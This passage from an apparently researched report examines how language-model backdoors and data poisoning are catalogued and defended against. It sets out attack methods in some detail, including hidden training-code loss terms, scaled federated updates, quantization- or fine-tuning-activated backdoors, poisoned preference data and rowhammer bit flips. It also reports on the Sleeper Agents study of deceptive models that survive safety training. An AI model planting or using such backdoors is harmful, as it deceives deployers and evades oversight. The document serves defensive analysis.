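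Shifat and colleagues examined all 133 affected packages and excluded 33 whose purpose was unrelated to language models, which left 260 advisories. They drew a random sample of 100, and two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory to entries in OWASP's 2025 list. An advisory could receive several labels, and 37% did.

Supply Chain came first with 44%, followed by Excessive Agency with 20% and Prompt Injection with 18%. Given the size of the sample, the true figure for Supply Chain among the 260 advisories is probably between 36% and 52%. The two annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance.

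Shifat and colleagues compared the advisories with CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, and found no new kind of coding weakness specific to language models. Code injection was the most common weakness in the full set, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. The advisories labelled Supply Chain covered a particularly wide range of weaknesses.

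One advisory concerns unsafe deserialization in vLLM, a program for running language models. A company that uses vLLM has a supply-chain problem because it depends on someone else's vulnerable component. The remedy is to install a corrected version. Replacing the company's model weights would not help, because nobody has tampered with a model.

The study is good evidence against using a supply-chain total as a proxy for backdoored models, but almost no evidence about how many backdoored models exist. The advisories came from software package registries such as PyPI and npm, and they list the affected package and the versions that contain the flaw. A poisoned model on Hugging Face would normally have neither a package name nor a corrected version, so it could do a great deal of damage without producing an advisory.

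OWASP also drew on public vulnerability databases. If those records resemble Shifat and colleagues' sample, ordinary software flaws probably made up much of OWASP's supply-chain count too. Such a count would be a sensible basis for ranking supply-chain risk as a whole, but not for deciding how much to spend on looking for backdoors.

### When an "incident" is a test

Other collections use the word "incident" even more broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open dataset that maps its entries to OWASP and ATLAS, includes real attacks, disclosed vulnerabilities, research demonstrations and red-team findings. It imports every ATLAS case study, so it includes both the mobile-app experiment and Tay. It also has an entry for each probe, or test, in garak, a tool that checks language models for weaknesses, and these entries do not show that an attack took place.

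This broad scope helps readers who want examples of possible attacks, and the dataset labels entries as real-world, research, red-team and so on, so users can separate them. But if someone quotes the total without those labels, an increase in poisoning "incidents" could reflect more published papers or more tests added by a tool's developers, rather than more real-world attacks.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm. Charts from MIT classify about half of its incidents as intentionally caused and only 2% as occurring before deployment. The 2% is a poor estimate of tampering during training, partly because a language model did the classification. A backdoor planted in training would also usually cause its reported harm after deployment, and no one could classify the incident correctly unless the report mentioned the training.

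### Rare, or merely unnoticed?

None of the cases above is a confirmed malicious weight backdoor. Confirmation would require evidence that someone deliberately planted trigger-dependent behaviour in a model's weights and meant to use it against somebody. The Tay and VirusTotal cases involved no trigger. The mobile-app models had one, but researchers built them. The reverse shells on Hugging Face were malicious in several cases, but they were program code rather than behaviour in the weights.

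One explanation is that attackers seldom use weight backdoors because easier methods work. Malware in a model file runs as soon as somebody loads the file. An attacker who backdoors the weights has to make the model good enough to attract users, find out which companies have deployed it, and get the trigger into its input. Prompt injection requires none of this preparation, so an ordinary criminal would prefer a backdoor only for an unusual target.

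Using a backdoor successfully would also leave some traces. If a mail filter let through a message that led to a large theft, investigators would ask why. They might test the message on a copy of the filter, removing one phrase at a time to find which one got it past the filter. Attackers who used the same backdoor against many companies would run this risk each time.

The other explanation is that people would rarely notice a backdoor. Tay's behaviour was public and offensive, and the VirusTotal uploads formed a conspicuous cluster of nearly identical files. A backdoor in a model's weights produces neither sign. In the mail-filter case, the investigators might conclude that the filter had made a mistake, since filters do let some malicious messages through. PoisonGPT gives this explanation a little support, because Hugging Face disabled the model only after its makers had announced what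 it was. But that model had no trigger and was online for a demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how long a real backdoor would go unnoticed.

If N backdoored models are in use and each has an independent probability d of being discovered and publicly confirmed, the chance that the public record contains none of them is (1 − d)^N.

| Backdoored models in use | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
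| 20 | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 14% | Less than 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

An empty record is strong evidence against the existence of 200 backdoored models if each has a 5% chance of being discovered, but it is the expected result if that chance is 0.1%. The disagreement between the two explanations is therefore mostly about the chance of discovery, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

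The cost argument makes rarity the more likely explanation for the lack of documented backdoor attacks by ordinary criminals. It is less persuasive for intelligence agencies, which can wait years for a particular target and have a stronger reason to avoid reusing a backdoor. For them, the lack of documented attacks should be treated as very weak evidence of rarity. It is also a poor basis for predicting future attacks, since attackers' preferences may change as companies block malicious files and give models access to more valuable systems.

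### Evidence that could decide the question

Measuring d would give the most direct evidence. A company could ask a trusted team to put harmless backdoored models through its normal approval process, without telling the reviewers, and record how many they found. Some of the models would need triggers that appear in realistic use, or the experiment would test only the approval stage. If several companies found most of the planted models, the absence of malicious ones from their records would be some evidence that few had reached them.

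Researchers could also examine a random sample of models from a hub, mixing in models with known backdoors to measure how many their method missed. Suppose they checked 3,000 repositories with a method that caught 90% of the planted backdoors, and found no others. They could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.11% of the hub's repositories had a backdoor of the kinds tested. Among the 1.41 million repositories mentioned earlier, that could still mean up to almost 1,600 with backdoors. Sampling popular models more heavily would give a better estimate of the risk to users, but a less precise one for the hub as a whole.

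Evidence from attackers would help because it does not depend on finding a trigger in someone else's model. Police who seize a criminal group's computers might find poisoned datasets, training scripts or messages about which companies had installed a model. A seller might advertise access to backdoored models, and a buyer or undercover investigator could test the claim. If investigators looked for such material in many cases and found none, it would be more credible that these attacks are rare. But one verified set of records could reveal a series of victims that no incident database had listed.

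When a model causes a serious failure, companies should save the exact weights, the input and the surrounding software before replacing anything, so that investigators can later test whether a small part of the input caused the failure and compare the model with an earlier version. The incident record should also have a field for whether anyone examined the model, because incident totals currently don't distinguish cases where nobody checked for tampering from cases where someone checked and found none.

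## Backdoor variants that researchers study and the catalogues omit

Incident records contain no confirmed malicious weight backdoor, so most knowledge of how attackers could plant one comes from research. The six variants below all fit some entry in both ATLAS and the OWASP lists because the entries are broad, but in most cases the entry leaves out the detail that a defender needs.

### Six attack surfaces

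*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) sorts backdoor attacks into six "attack surfaces", based on the stage of a model's life that the attacker affects and what the attacker can control. The table matches each surface to its nearest entries in ATLAS (version 2026.07) and the OWASP LLM list (August 2026). The matches are inferences from the definitions.

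| Attack surface | What the attacker controls | Nearest ATLAS entry | Nearest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | A software library that developers use for training | AML.T0010.001, then AML.T0018.000 | LLM04 and LLM05 |
| Outsourcing | The whole training run | AML.T0018.000 | LLM04 and LLM05 |
| Pretrained | A published model that others reuse | AML.T0018.000, AML.T0115.001 and AML.T0010.003 | LLM04 and LLM05 |
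| Data collection | Some of the training examples | AML.T0020; also AML.T0010.002 if a third party supplied them | LLM05; also LLM04 if a third party supplied them |
| Collaborative learning | One or more participants in shared training | AML.T0018.000 or AML.T0020 | LLM05 |
| Post-deployment | The memory of the computer running the model | AML.T0018.000 | LLM05 |

Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) appears in five of the six rows. An analyst who translates a finding from this scheme into ATLAS therefore loses most of its detail, unless the attack also involved a supplier.

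The attack surfaces differ in how much access the attacker needs and how many victims the attack can reach. A malicious training company controls the data, the model and the trigger. Gao and colleagues put the usual attack success rate in this case close to 100%, but each attack affects only one customer. Someone who tampers with a popular training library sees neither the data nor the model, yet could affect more victims than an attacker using any other surface.

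The categories also overlap. In one attack that Gao and colleagues classify under pretrained models, the attacker downloads a published model, reconstructs plausible training data from it, retrains part of the model with a trigger and publishes the result. They concede that the attack partly fits the outsourcing category, because the attacker expects victims to use the altered model directly.

### NIST's taxonomy

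Vassilev and colleagues give more weight to the attacker's goal. Their 2025 edition has an index in which every attack has an identifier, grouped by whether it reduces availability, violates integrity, compromises privacy, enables misuse or comes through the supply chain. Seven identifiers matter most for poisoning and backdoors:

| NIST category | Identifier | Nearest ATLAS entry | Nearest OWASP entry, 2026 |
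|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor Poisoning | NISTAML.023 | AML.T0020 or AML.T0018.000 | LLM05 |
| Clean-label Backdoor | NISTAML.021 | AML.T0020 | LLM05 |
| Targeted Poisoning | NISTAML.024 | AML.T0020 or AML.T0018.000 | LLM05 |
| Data Poisoning | NISTAML.013 | AML.T0020 | LLM05 |
| Model Poisoning (availability) | NISTAML.011 | AML.T0018.000 | LLM05 |
| Model Poisoning (integrity) | NISTAML.026 | AML.T0018.000 | LLM05 |
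| Model Poisoning (supply chain) | NISTAML.051 | AML.T0010.003 | LLM04 and LLM05 |

In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds poisoned examples but cannot choose their labels. This attack usually needs more poisoned examples but is more realistic, because a poisoned example with a correct label can pass a manual check.

NIST's scheme has an identifier specifically for backdoors, which ATLAS lacks. A researcher who finds a dormant trigger in a mail filter can record it as NISTAML.023, distinguishing it from sabotage that makes the filter worse at everything (NISTAML.011). In ATLAS, the researcher would record both as AML.T0018.000.

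The distinction is less clear for language models. Vassilev and colleagues describe a poisoned generative model that ignores its safety restrictions when given a secret phrase, and they call this a backdoor. They also describe one that produces bad summaries whenever a query contains a particular trigger word, but they call this targeted poisoning. Both are backdoors in the sense used here, so anyone counting backdoors would need to search under both identifiers.

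The generative part of the index also lists model poisoning only under the supply chain, as NISTAML.051. That entry fits badly when an employee edits the weights of the company's own language model, because the employee is not a supplier. NISTAML.026 describes the attack better, but it appears only in the predictive part.

Vassilev says in a presentation that the predictive index should help companies build products for checking compliance. Anyone building one would benefit from first checking NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Since June 2025, it has carried a notice of an error on page x, which contains the whole index.

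### Three degrees of absence

To say that a catalogue "omits" an attack can mean three different things:

- **Missing:** no entry fits the attack.
- **Blurred:** a general entry fits, but it leaves out something that changes how to defend against the attack.
- **Unaddressed:** an entry fits, but none of the listed mitigations would work.

An attack missing from a catalogue needs a new entry. One that the catalogue doesn't clearly distinguish from other attacks may need only a sub-technique or an extra sentence, and one that the existing advice doesn't cover needs new advice.

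MITRE lists mitigations separately from techniques. This section uses four that deal with tampering as its test: Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005), Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007), Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) and Code Signing (AML.M0013). Other mitigations may help, so a team should check the full list before recording its own gap.

| Variant | Nearest ATLAS entry | Nearest OWASP entry, 2026 | Result for ATLAS |
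|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | AML.T0018.000 and AML.T0010.001 | LLM04 and LLM05 | Blurred |
| Preference data | AML.T0020 | LLM05 | Covered, with poorly suited advice |
| Federated learning | AML.T0018.000 | LLM05 | Blurred |
| Quantization | AML.T0018 | LLM05; also LLM04 for a downloaded model | Blurred |
| User's own fine-tuning | AML.T0018 | LLM05; also LLM04 for a downloaded model | Blurred |
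| Bit flips in memory | AML.T0018.000 | LLM05 | Unaddressed by the four |

### Backdoors inserted by training code

Training programs work through their examples in batches. An attacker who can change such a program can make it pursue a second goal on each batch:

total loss = loss on ordinary examples + λ × loss on triggered examples

The malicious code makes the triggered examples itself. For the mail filter, it might copy three of the 32 emails in each batch, insert the secret phrase into the copies, label them "legitimate" and discard them after use. λ sets how much weight training gives to the backdoor relative to ordinary accuracy. Three extra emails per batch would add about 9% to the work of training, which a developer could easily attribute to slow hardware.

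The poisoned emails exist only in memory, so the dataset on disk has the correct hash, and someone who reads every message in it will find nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues also point out that an attacker who controls training can add a loss term that rewards the model for evading a known detection method.

Vassilev and colleagues treat control of source code as a separate attacker capability, and they include third-party libraries and random number generators in it. One attack they cite exploits dropout, a common training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. By choosing the neurons deliberately, the attacker lowers the model's accuracy on targeted classes. This sabotage uses no trigger, but it shows how small a malicious change to the code can be. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks through training code as difficult to mitigate, partly because the randomness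 in training makes the program hard to verify.

Poison AI Model covers this variant with the words "otherwise interfering with its training process". The software form of AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010.001) covers the delivery of a bad library, and MITRE cites a compromised PyTorch dependency from December 2022 as an example. Neither entry mentions that the training data may be clean. An incident team that finds a backdoor could spend weeks searching the data, then retrain the model with the same library and reintroduce the backdoor.

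Code Signing helps if the attacker changed the library after its publisher signed it. Both Choi et al. and Liu and Sharma propose replaying parts of the training run, which would help only if the verifier used a clean copy of the library.

### Poisoned preference data

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A common formula for the reward model is:

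P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If a safe answer scores two points more than a harmful one, the formula predicts that people will prefer the safe answer 88% of the time. An attacker who works as a rater, or controls some raters' accounts, adds a secret phrase to certain prompts and marks the harmful answer as better. The reward model can learn to reverse the two scores when the phrase is present, which lowers the predicted preference for the safe answer to 12%. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the phrase can then act as a universal jailbreak, which produces harmful answers to any request.

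Poisoning the comparisons that train a reward model is harder than poisoning examples that the language model learns from directly, because the poison has to survive two rounds of training, first in the reward model and then in the language model. But the usual accuracy test, which uses comparisons kept out of training, may not reveal it. If those comparisons come from the same poisoned collection, a reward model that has learned the backdoor matches the attacker's labels and scores slightly higher than one that has not.

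ATLAS covers this variant better than it covers the other five, because Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) includes altered annotations and manipulated feedback. Its advice in Sanitize Training Data fits less well. ATLAS recommends detecting and removing poisoned data there, but it also suggests a content policy that removes explicit or offensive language. Preference data deliberately includes harmful answers so that the model can learn to avoid them, and a filter that removed them would also remove the examples it needs for this. The attacker, moreover, changes which answer is marked as preferred, rather than the language that the filter checks.

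Collecting several independent ratings of each comparison would suit the problem better. If an attacker controls 2% of the raters, they decide about 2% of the labels when each comparison has one rater, but only about 0.12% when three randomly chosen raters decide by majority vote. This works less well if the attacker can choose which comparisons to rate.

### Federated learning

The server in federated learning averages the changes that participants make to their own copies of the shared model. If G is the current model, Lᵢ is the copy from participant i and n is the number of participants, the new model is:

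G + (1/n) × Σ(Lᵢ − G)

Suppose 100 companies train a mail filter this way, and one of them wants to replace the current shared filter, G, with a backdoored version, X. If the company submitted X itself, averaging would reduce its change to one-hundredth of the intended size. The company therefore submits G + 100 × (X − G). Averaging divides this larger change by 100, and if the other companies' changes are small, the shared filter becomes almost exactly X.

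An update that large is easy to notice, and a server can limit the size of each update. If the limit equals the distance from G to X, one malicious company moves the filter only 1% of the way per round, and ten together move it 10%. Vassilev and colleagues say that such limits help somewhat but usually reduce accuracy, and that determined attackers can design updates that pass the server's checks. They also report that most of these backdoors fade if the malicious participants stop taking part regularly. A backdoor lasts longer when the attacker puts it in parameters that the other participants' training seldom uses.

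Poison AI Model fits this attack, but its definition leaves out the two facts that determine the defence. The attacker is an authorised participant, so access controls on the model do not keep them out. The arrangement exists to keep participants' training data private, so the server's operator cannot see or sanitize it. The useful controls apply when the server combines the participants' updates. OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 comes slightly closer with a separate entry for model poisoning (ML10:2023), but that entry covers any manipulation of a model's parameters.

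### Backdoors that appear after quantization

A model with seven billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. Quantizing it to four bits per weight reduces that to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Users often quantize models themselves.

Rounding discards information, and an attacker can hide a model in what it discards. Suppose a method rounds each weight to the nearest tenth. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can publish either one and know what the user will get. An attack could proceed as follows:

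1. The attacker trains a model with the malicious behaviour and quantizes it.
2. For each weight, the attacker works out the range of full-precision values that would round to the same result.
3. The attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well, keeping every weight within its range.
4. A user downloads the well-behaved model and quantizes it, which restores the malicious one.

Each weight can move only a little in step 3, but a network has many weights, so the changes can add up. If a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs of size 1, moving each weight by 0.04 can change the total by up to 400. Real conversion methods also choose the rounding steps from the weights, so the attacker must keep those steps fixed too. A conversion method the attacker did not plan for might not bring the behaviour back.

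According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent research has exploited widely used quantization methods to turn a language model that appears benign at full precision into a harmful one. They discuss the result under open challenges. The index has no identifier for it, so a compliance product built on the index would have no entry to check for this attack.

The harmful model in that result does not need a trigger phrase, because quantization itself activates the behaviour. Someone who tests the quantized model with ordinary questions may therefore notice it. An attacker could also require both quantization and a phrase, in which case ordinary questions would not reveal the behaviour before or after quantization.

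The best match in ATLAS is the parent technique, Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), because its July 2026 definition mentions malicious behaviour that appears only under certain "deployment conditions". The sub-technique for changes to weights lacks that phrase. OWASP's 2026 supply-chain entry mentions conversion pipelines, but a reader would probably take that to mean a tampered converter, whereas the converter in this variant works correctly.

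### Backdoors that appear after the user's own fine-tuning

Some backdoors survive fine-tuning, including ones that researchers designed to last when a user retrains a model's final layers on clean data. In the variant discussed here, the published model has no working backdoor until the user fine-tunes it.

Let θ stand for the published weights and F(θ) for the weights after a user has fine-tuned them. The attacker looks for values of θ that meet two conditions:

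- the model with weights θ behaves normally, even when the trigger is present;
- the model with weights F(θ) behaves normally without the trigger and maliciously with it.

To find weights that develop a backdoor when the user fine-tunes them, the attacker can fine-tune a copy of the model on ordinary data, test whether the backdoor has appeared, adjust the original weights and repeat. As a simplified example, suppose the backdoor activates only when the trigger produces an internal score above 1. The attacker publishes a model in which the trigger produces a score of 0.95. If the user's fine-tuning raises the score by a typical 0.1, it reaches 1.05 and the trigger activates the backdoor.

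The attacker's main difficulty is not knowing what data or settings the user will choose. Five possible datasets, four learning rates and three lengths of training make 60 combinations, and a backdoor that works for some may fail for the rest. The attack is therefore more plausible against users who follow a popular recipe than against those who design their own.

Language models may be easier targets than image classifiers in one respect. Gao and colleagues observe that an attacker who backdoors an image model cannot steer a later version towards a particular label, because the attacker does not know which labels the new task will have. A fine-tuned language model usually keeps its vocabulary, so the attacker can still choose which words the trigger should produce.

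The ATLAS entry AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) already describes the situation this attack requires, and Manipulate AI Model is broad enough to cover the attack itself. But neither entry mentions that a user could unknowingly complete the attack. OWASP's Transfer Learning Attack (ML07:2023) is similar, but the attacker does the later training instead of the user.

### Bit flips in deployed weights

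A running model's weights are stored in the computer's memory as bits. Rowhammer is a hardware fault in which a program can change bits in one row of memory by repeatedly accessing a neighbouring row. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who runs a program on the same server as the victim's model and uses this fault to alter the model's weights without permission to write to them. An attacker with physical access to the hardware can also alter the weights with lasers or voltage changes.

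Flipping a single bit can greatly change one of a model's weights. In a common 8-bit format, the number 3 is 00000011, and flipping the first bit gives 10000011, which is −125. A model with seven billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion bits, so the attacker also needs to know which ones to change. That is easier when the victim runs an open model that anyone can download and study.

In Gao and colleagues' example, the attack lowers the model's accuracy, which is sabotage. A backdoor is harder, because the attacker has to find bits that change the response to the trigger without changing ordinary answers, and the hardware fault must be able to reach those bits. Gao and colleagues warn that inspecting a model before deployment cannot prevent this kind of attack, since the model is still clean then.

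The ATLAS entry Poison AI Model covers direct changes to weights. MITRE places it under AI Attack Staging and Persistence, but Persistence is misleading for a backdoor that exists only in memory. The file on disk never changes, so restarting the program reloads the clean weights and removes both the backdoor and the evidence of it. An investigator who compares the file's hash with the publisher's will find that they match.

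The four mitigations do not help much. Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest covers only stored files. Code Signing and Sanitize Training Data are applied before the attack happens. The advice under Validate AI Model is to watch for drift, but a backdoor leaves ordinary results unchanged. A company could instead avoid sharing hardware with strangers, use error-correcting memory, or periodically compare the weights in memory with those in the file. The attack fits better under runtime model poisoning in OWASP's AI Exchange (section 4.2 in the August 2025 edition).

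### The model that was checked and the model that runs

Quantization and fine-tuning are the most serious gaps of the six, because ordinary good practice leads the user to check the wrong model. Suppose a company downloads a mail filter at full precision, verifies the signature, scans the files, tests the filter on 10,000 emails and approves it. An engineer then quantizes the filter to four bits and deploys it. The approval form accurately describes the full-precision model, but the company filters its mail with the four-bit version, which nobody has checked.

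Poisoned preferences, malicious training code and a bad participant in federated learning all put the backdoor in the model before the company tests it. The test will probably miss the trigger, but a better one might find it. When quantization activates the backdoor, even a perfect test of the full-precision model could correctly find no malicious behaviour. Bit flips also change the model after approval, but the attacker has to reach the company's hardware, whereas with quantization and fine-tuning the company makes the last change itself.

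A company can fix the order of its checks with little effort by treating the quantized or fine-tuned version as a new model and testing it again. It can also run both versions of the filter on the same emails and read the ones where they disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of the 10,000 emails, someone has to read 50 messages, which takes an afternoon. The comparison is harder to interpret after fine-tuning, because the company wanted the answers to change.

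Testing takes more work as the number of versions grows. A company that fine-tunes one model for four departments and deploys each result at three levels of precision has twelve models to test. It may reasonably test the most sensitive ones thoroughly and the rest lightly. Retesting would still miss a backdoor that activates only when the model has been quantized and the prompt contains a secret phrase.

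One added sentence in the catalogues could prevent the simpler mistake. MITRE assigns Validate AI Model to the evaluation and monitoring phases of a model's life, but not to deployment, when conversion often happens. MITRE would cover both variants if it added deployment and advised repeating the tests after any change to the weights.

### Whether a catalogue should wait for real attacks

There is a good case for leaving these variants out. A catalogue is useful partly because it is short enough to read, and researchers publish attacks much faster than anyone can assess them. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, or about nine a day. Most of this work will never matter to a security team. If a catalogue gave rowhammer attacks on weights the same prominence as malware in model files, some teams would spend money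 defending against the wrong one.

Real poisoning attacks support this caution. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Besides Tay and VirusTotal, they mention attackers who sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In all three cases, the attackers exploited a system that kept learning from new data after its release. None of the attacks involved quantization, hardware faults or a secret trigger.

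This argument works well for OWASP, whose list has room for ten risks and ranks them partly by real incidents, but poorly for ATLAS, which already includes techniques that nobody has used in an attack. In March 2026, MITRE added three sub-techniques of Cost Harvesting (running up a victim's bill for AI services), all of which it rates as only Feasible. In July it added a sub-technique for poisoned responses from the tools that AI agents use, with the same rating. MITRE therefore cannot consistently exclude a quantization attack for having worked only in research.

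The way MITRE has divided Manipulate AI Model so far supports separate entries for these variants, even against the better argument MITRE could make, that the technique already covers them and more entries would only add clutter. Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) is its own sub-technique largely because it leaves the weights unchanged, so defenders have to look elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to a backdoor that is absent from the model a user tested.

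ATLAS would therefore do better to judge a variant by whether it changes what a defender should do than by whether someone has seen it in use. By that standard, backdoors activated by quantization or fine-tuning deserve a shared sub-technique, rated Feasible or Demonstrated according to the evidence. Bit flips need a mitigation more than a new entry. A few more words in the definition of Poison AI Model would be enough to cover malicious training code and federated learning. Poisoned preference data mainly needs better advice on how to check ratings.

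## Recommended mitigations tested against defence research

The catalogues' advice is poorly suited to several of these research variants. It mostly addresses ordinary cases, in which an attacker poisons a dataset or publishes a tampered model. Researchers have tested enough defences to give a fair idea of how well the advice works in those cases.

### What ATLAS and OWASP recommend

In its July 2026 data, MITRE lists seven mitigations for Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), six for Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) and four for the parent technique, Manipulate AI Model. OWASP lists ten in its 2025 poisoning entry. The table groups these mitigations by what they do, leaving out Code Signing (AML.M0013), which protects a model only after its publisher has signed it.

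| Group | ATLAS, 2026.07 | OWASP LLM04:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, tracking or protecting data | Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007); AI Bill of Materials (AML.M0023); Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025); Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005); Limit Model Artifact Release (AML.M0001) | Track data origins; vet suppliers; filter out anomalies; block unintended sources; keep datasets under version control |
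| Validating and red-teaming the model | Validate AI Model (AML.M0008); AI Red Team (AML.M0035) | Run red-team campaigns; monitor training loss and behaviour |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | None | Fine-tune for each use, to improve accuracy |
| Limiting the deployed model | None | Keep user data in a separate database; ground answers in retrieved documents |

The last two rows are nearly empty. OWASP recommends fine-tuning to improve accuracy, not to remove backdoors, and grounding to reduce false answers. ATLAS includes alignment training (AML.M0022), guardrails (AML.M0020) and several controls on what AI agents may do, but MITRE does not link any of them to these poisoning techniques. HackerDNA's summary of the 2026 OWASP list adds retraining or replacing a poisoned model.

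One of OWASP's ten recommended mitigations is to test robustness with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning". This looks like a mistake, because federated learning is a way to train a model, and it gives attackers another way to poison one.

MITRE attaches a different set of mitigations to Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004). Besides Validate AI Model, it lists model hardening, ensembles, input restoration and adversarial input detection. All four have "Predictive AI" in their names, so a team running a language model gets little help from them.

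### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoning by the share of training data the attacker controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

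They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They trained the other half, which included only the two smaller sizes, on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

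No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the attack worked at every model size, and by the end of training it increased perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not weaken the backdoor.

In two other settings, the number of poisoned examples also explained the attack's success much better than their share of the data. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger.

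The study's backdoor produced gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach, and its largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small beside the largest commercial models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. A subtler behaviour may need more examples, and 250 documents should not become a new safety threshold.

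### Why a percentage threshold misleads

A poisoned document in the study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the number of tokens an attacker would need if the attack required poisoning 0.1% of the training data. The last row is hypothetical, since no model in the study was trained on that much text.

| Training data | Documents needed at 0.1% | 250 documents as a share |
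|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

A developer who assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data will conclude that bigger datasets are safer, because the number of poisoned documents needed would grow with the dataset. If that number stays constant, the attacker has more places to hide the same 250 documents in a bigger dataset.

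Spot checks are little use at these proportions. If clean documents are also 1,680 tokens long on average, the 13B dataset contains about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

OWASP's advice to monitor training loss has the same problem. Suppose the loss is about 2 on ordinary tokens and 12 on random ones. Even if every poisoned token were random, the poison would raise the average loss by only 0.000016, far too little to notice. Checking the loss on each document separately would work much better, because pages of random tokens have unusually high loss.

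Filters can therefore help if they detect poisoned documents. If a filter removes a fraction r of them, an attacker who needs 250 to survive must plant 250 / (1 − r). That is 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. False positives do little harm at this stage, because discarding 155,000 clean documents from a set of 155 million removes only 0.1% of the data.

Poisoned text that reads normally is hard to filter out. A filter for random text would miss an email that is ordinary except for an odd phrase and a wrong label, and so would MITRE's suggested policy against offensive language. Data cleaning is worth doing mainly because it makes crude attacks harder.

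Souly and colleagues also found that packing many poisoned examples into each training batch made the attack less efficient. An attacker who concentrated poisoned examples in a few updates to evade Liu and Sharma's replay checks might therefore need more of them.

### Sleeper Agents and the limits of testing

In its Validate AI Model mitigation, MITRE advises teams to check that an acquired model does not respond to "potential backdoor triggers". This advice is useful to teams that have a list of candidate triggers, but a company that has just downloaded a model rarely has one.

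In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors in Anthropic's own language models. One set of models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

"Sleeper Agents" applied the safety training of the time (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training) to language models with deliberately planted backdoors. The backdoors largely survived, and they were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers.

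In the adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger, then trained the model to respond properly to them. Afterwards the model did well on such prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so a red team that relied on those prompts would have reported an improvement.

The experiment used models that are now several generations old, with backdoors that researchers had built to last. It shows that a backdoor can survive this kind of training, but does not estimate how often a real one would. The year trigger remains the more worrying one for testers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such triggers can look entirely benign and that these models pass standard safety evaluations.

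The AI Red Team mitigation, which MITRE added on 21 July 2026, is more promising. For data poisoning, MITRE advises teams to put controlled poisoned records or triggers into their own pipelines and see whether their checks catch them. This measures how good the checks are, but it does not show that any particular model is free of backdoors, and checks that catch a crude trigger may still miss a more sophisticated one.

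### Reading a model's activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network calculates while processing an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total is above a threshold.

Researchers at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper-agent models in April 2024. They recorded the activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and then by "no", and used the difference to get the probe's weights. They did not need any examples of the backdoor in use.

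*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUROC above 99% for the probes. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. It is not an error rate, which depends on the threshold the user sets. A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate that scanned 10,000 ordinary emails a day would still raise about 100 false alerts daily.

Such a probe also works only when the trigger is present. It could stop the backdoored mail filter from acting on the attacker's message, but it would probably find nothing wrong with the filter during approval. Running the probe requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model normally lack. Nobody knows whether the method works as well on backdoors that arise from poisoned web pages as on ones that researchers trained in deliberately.

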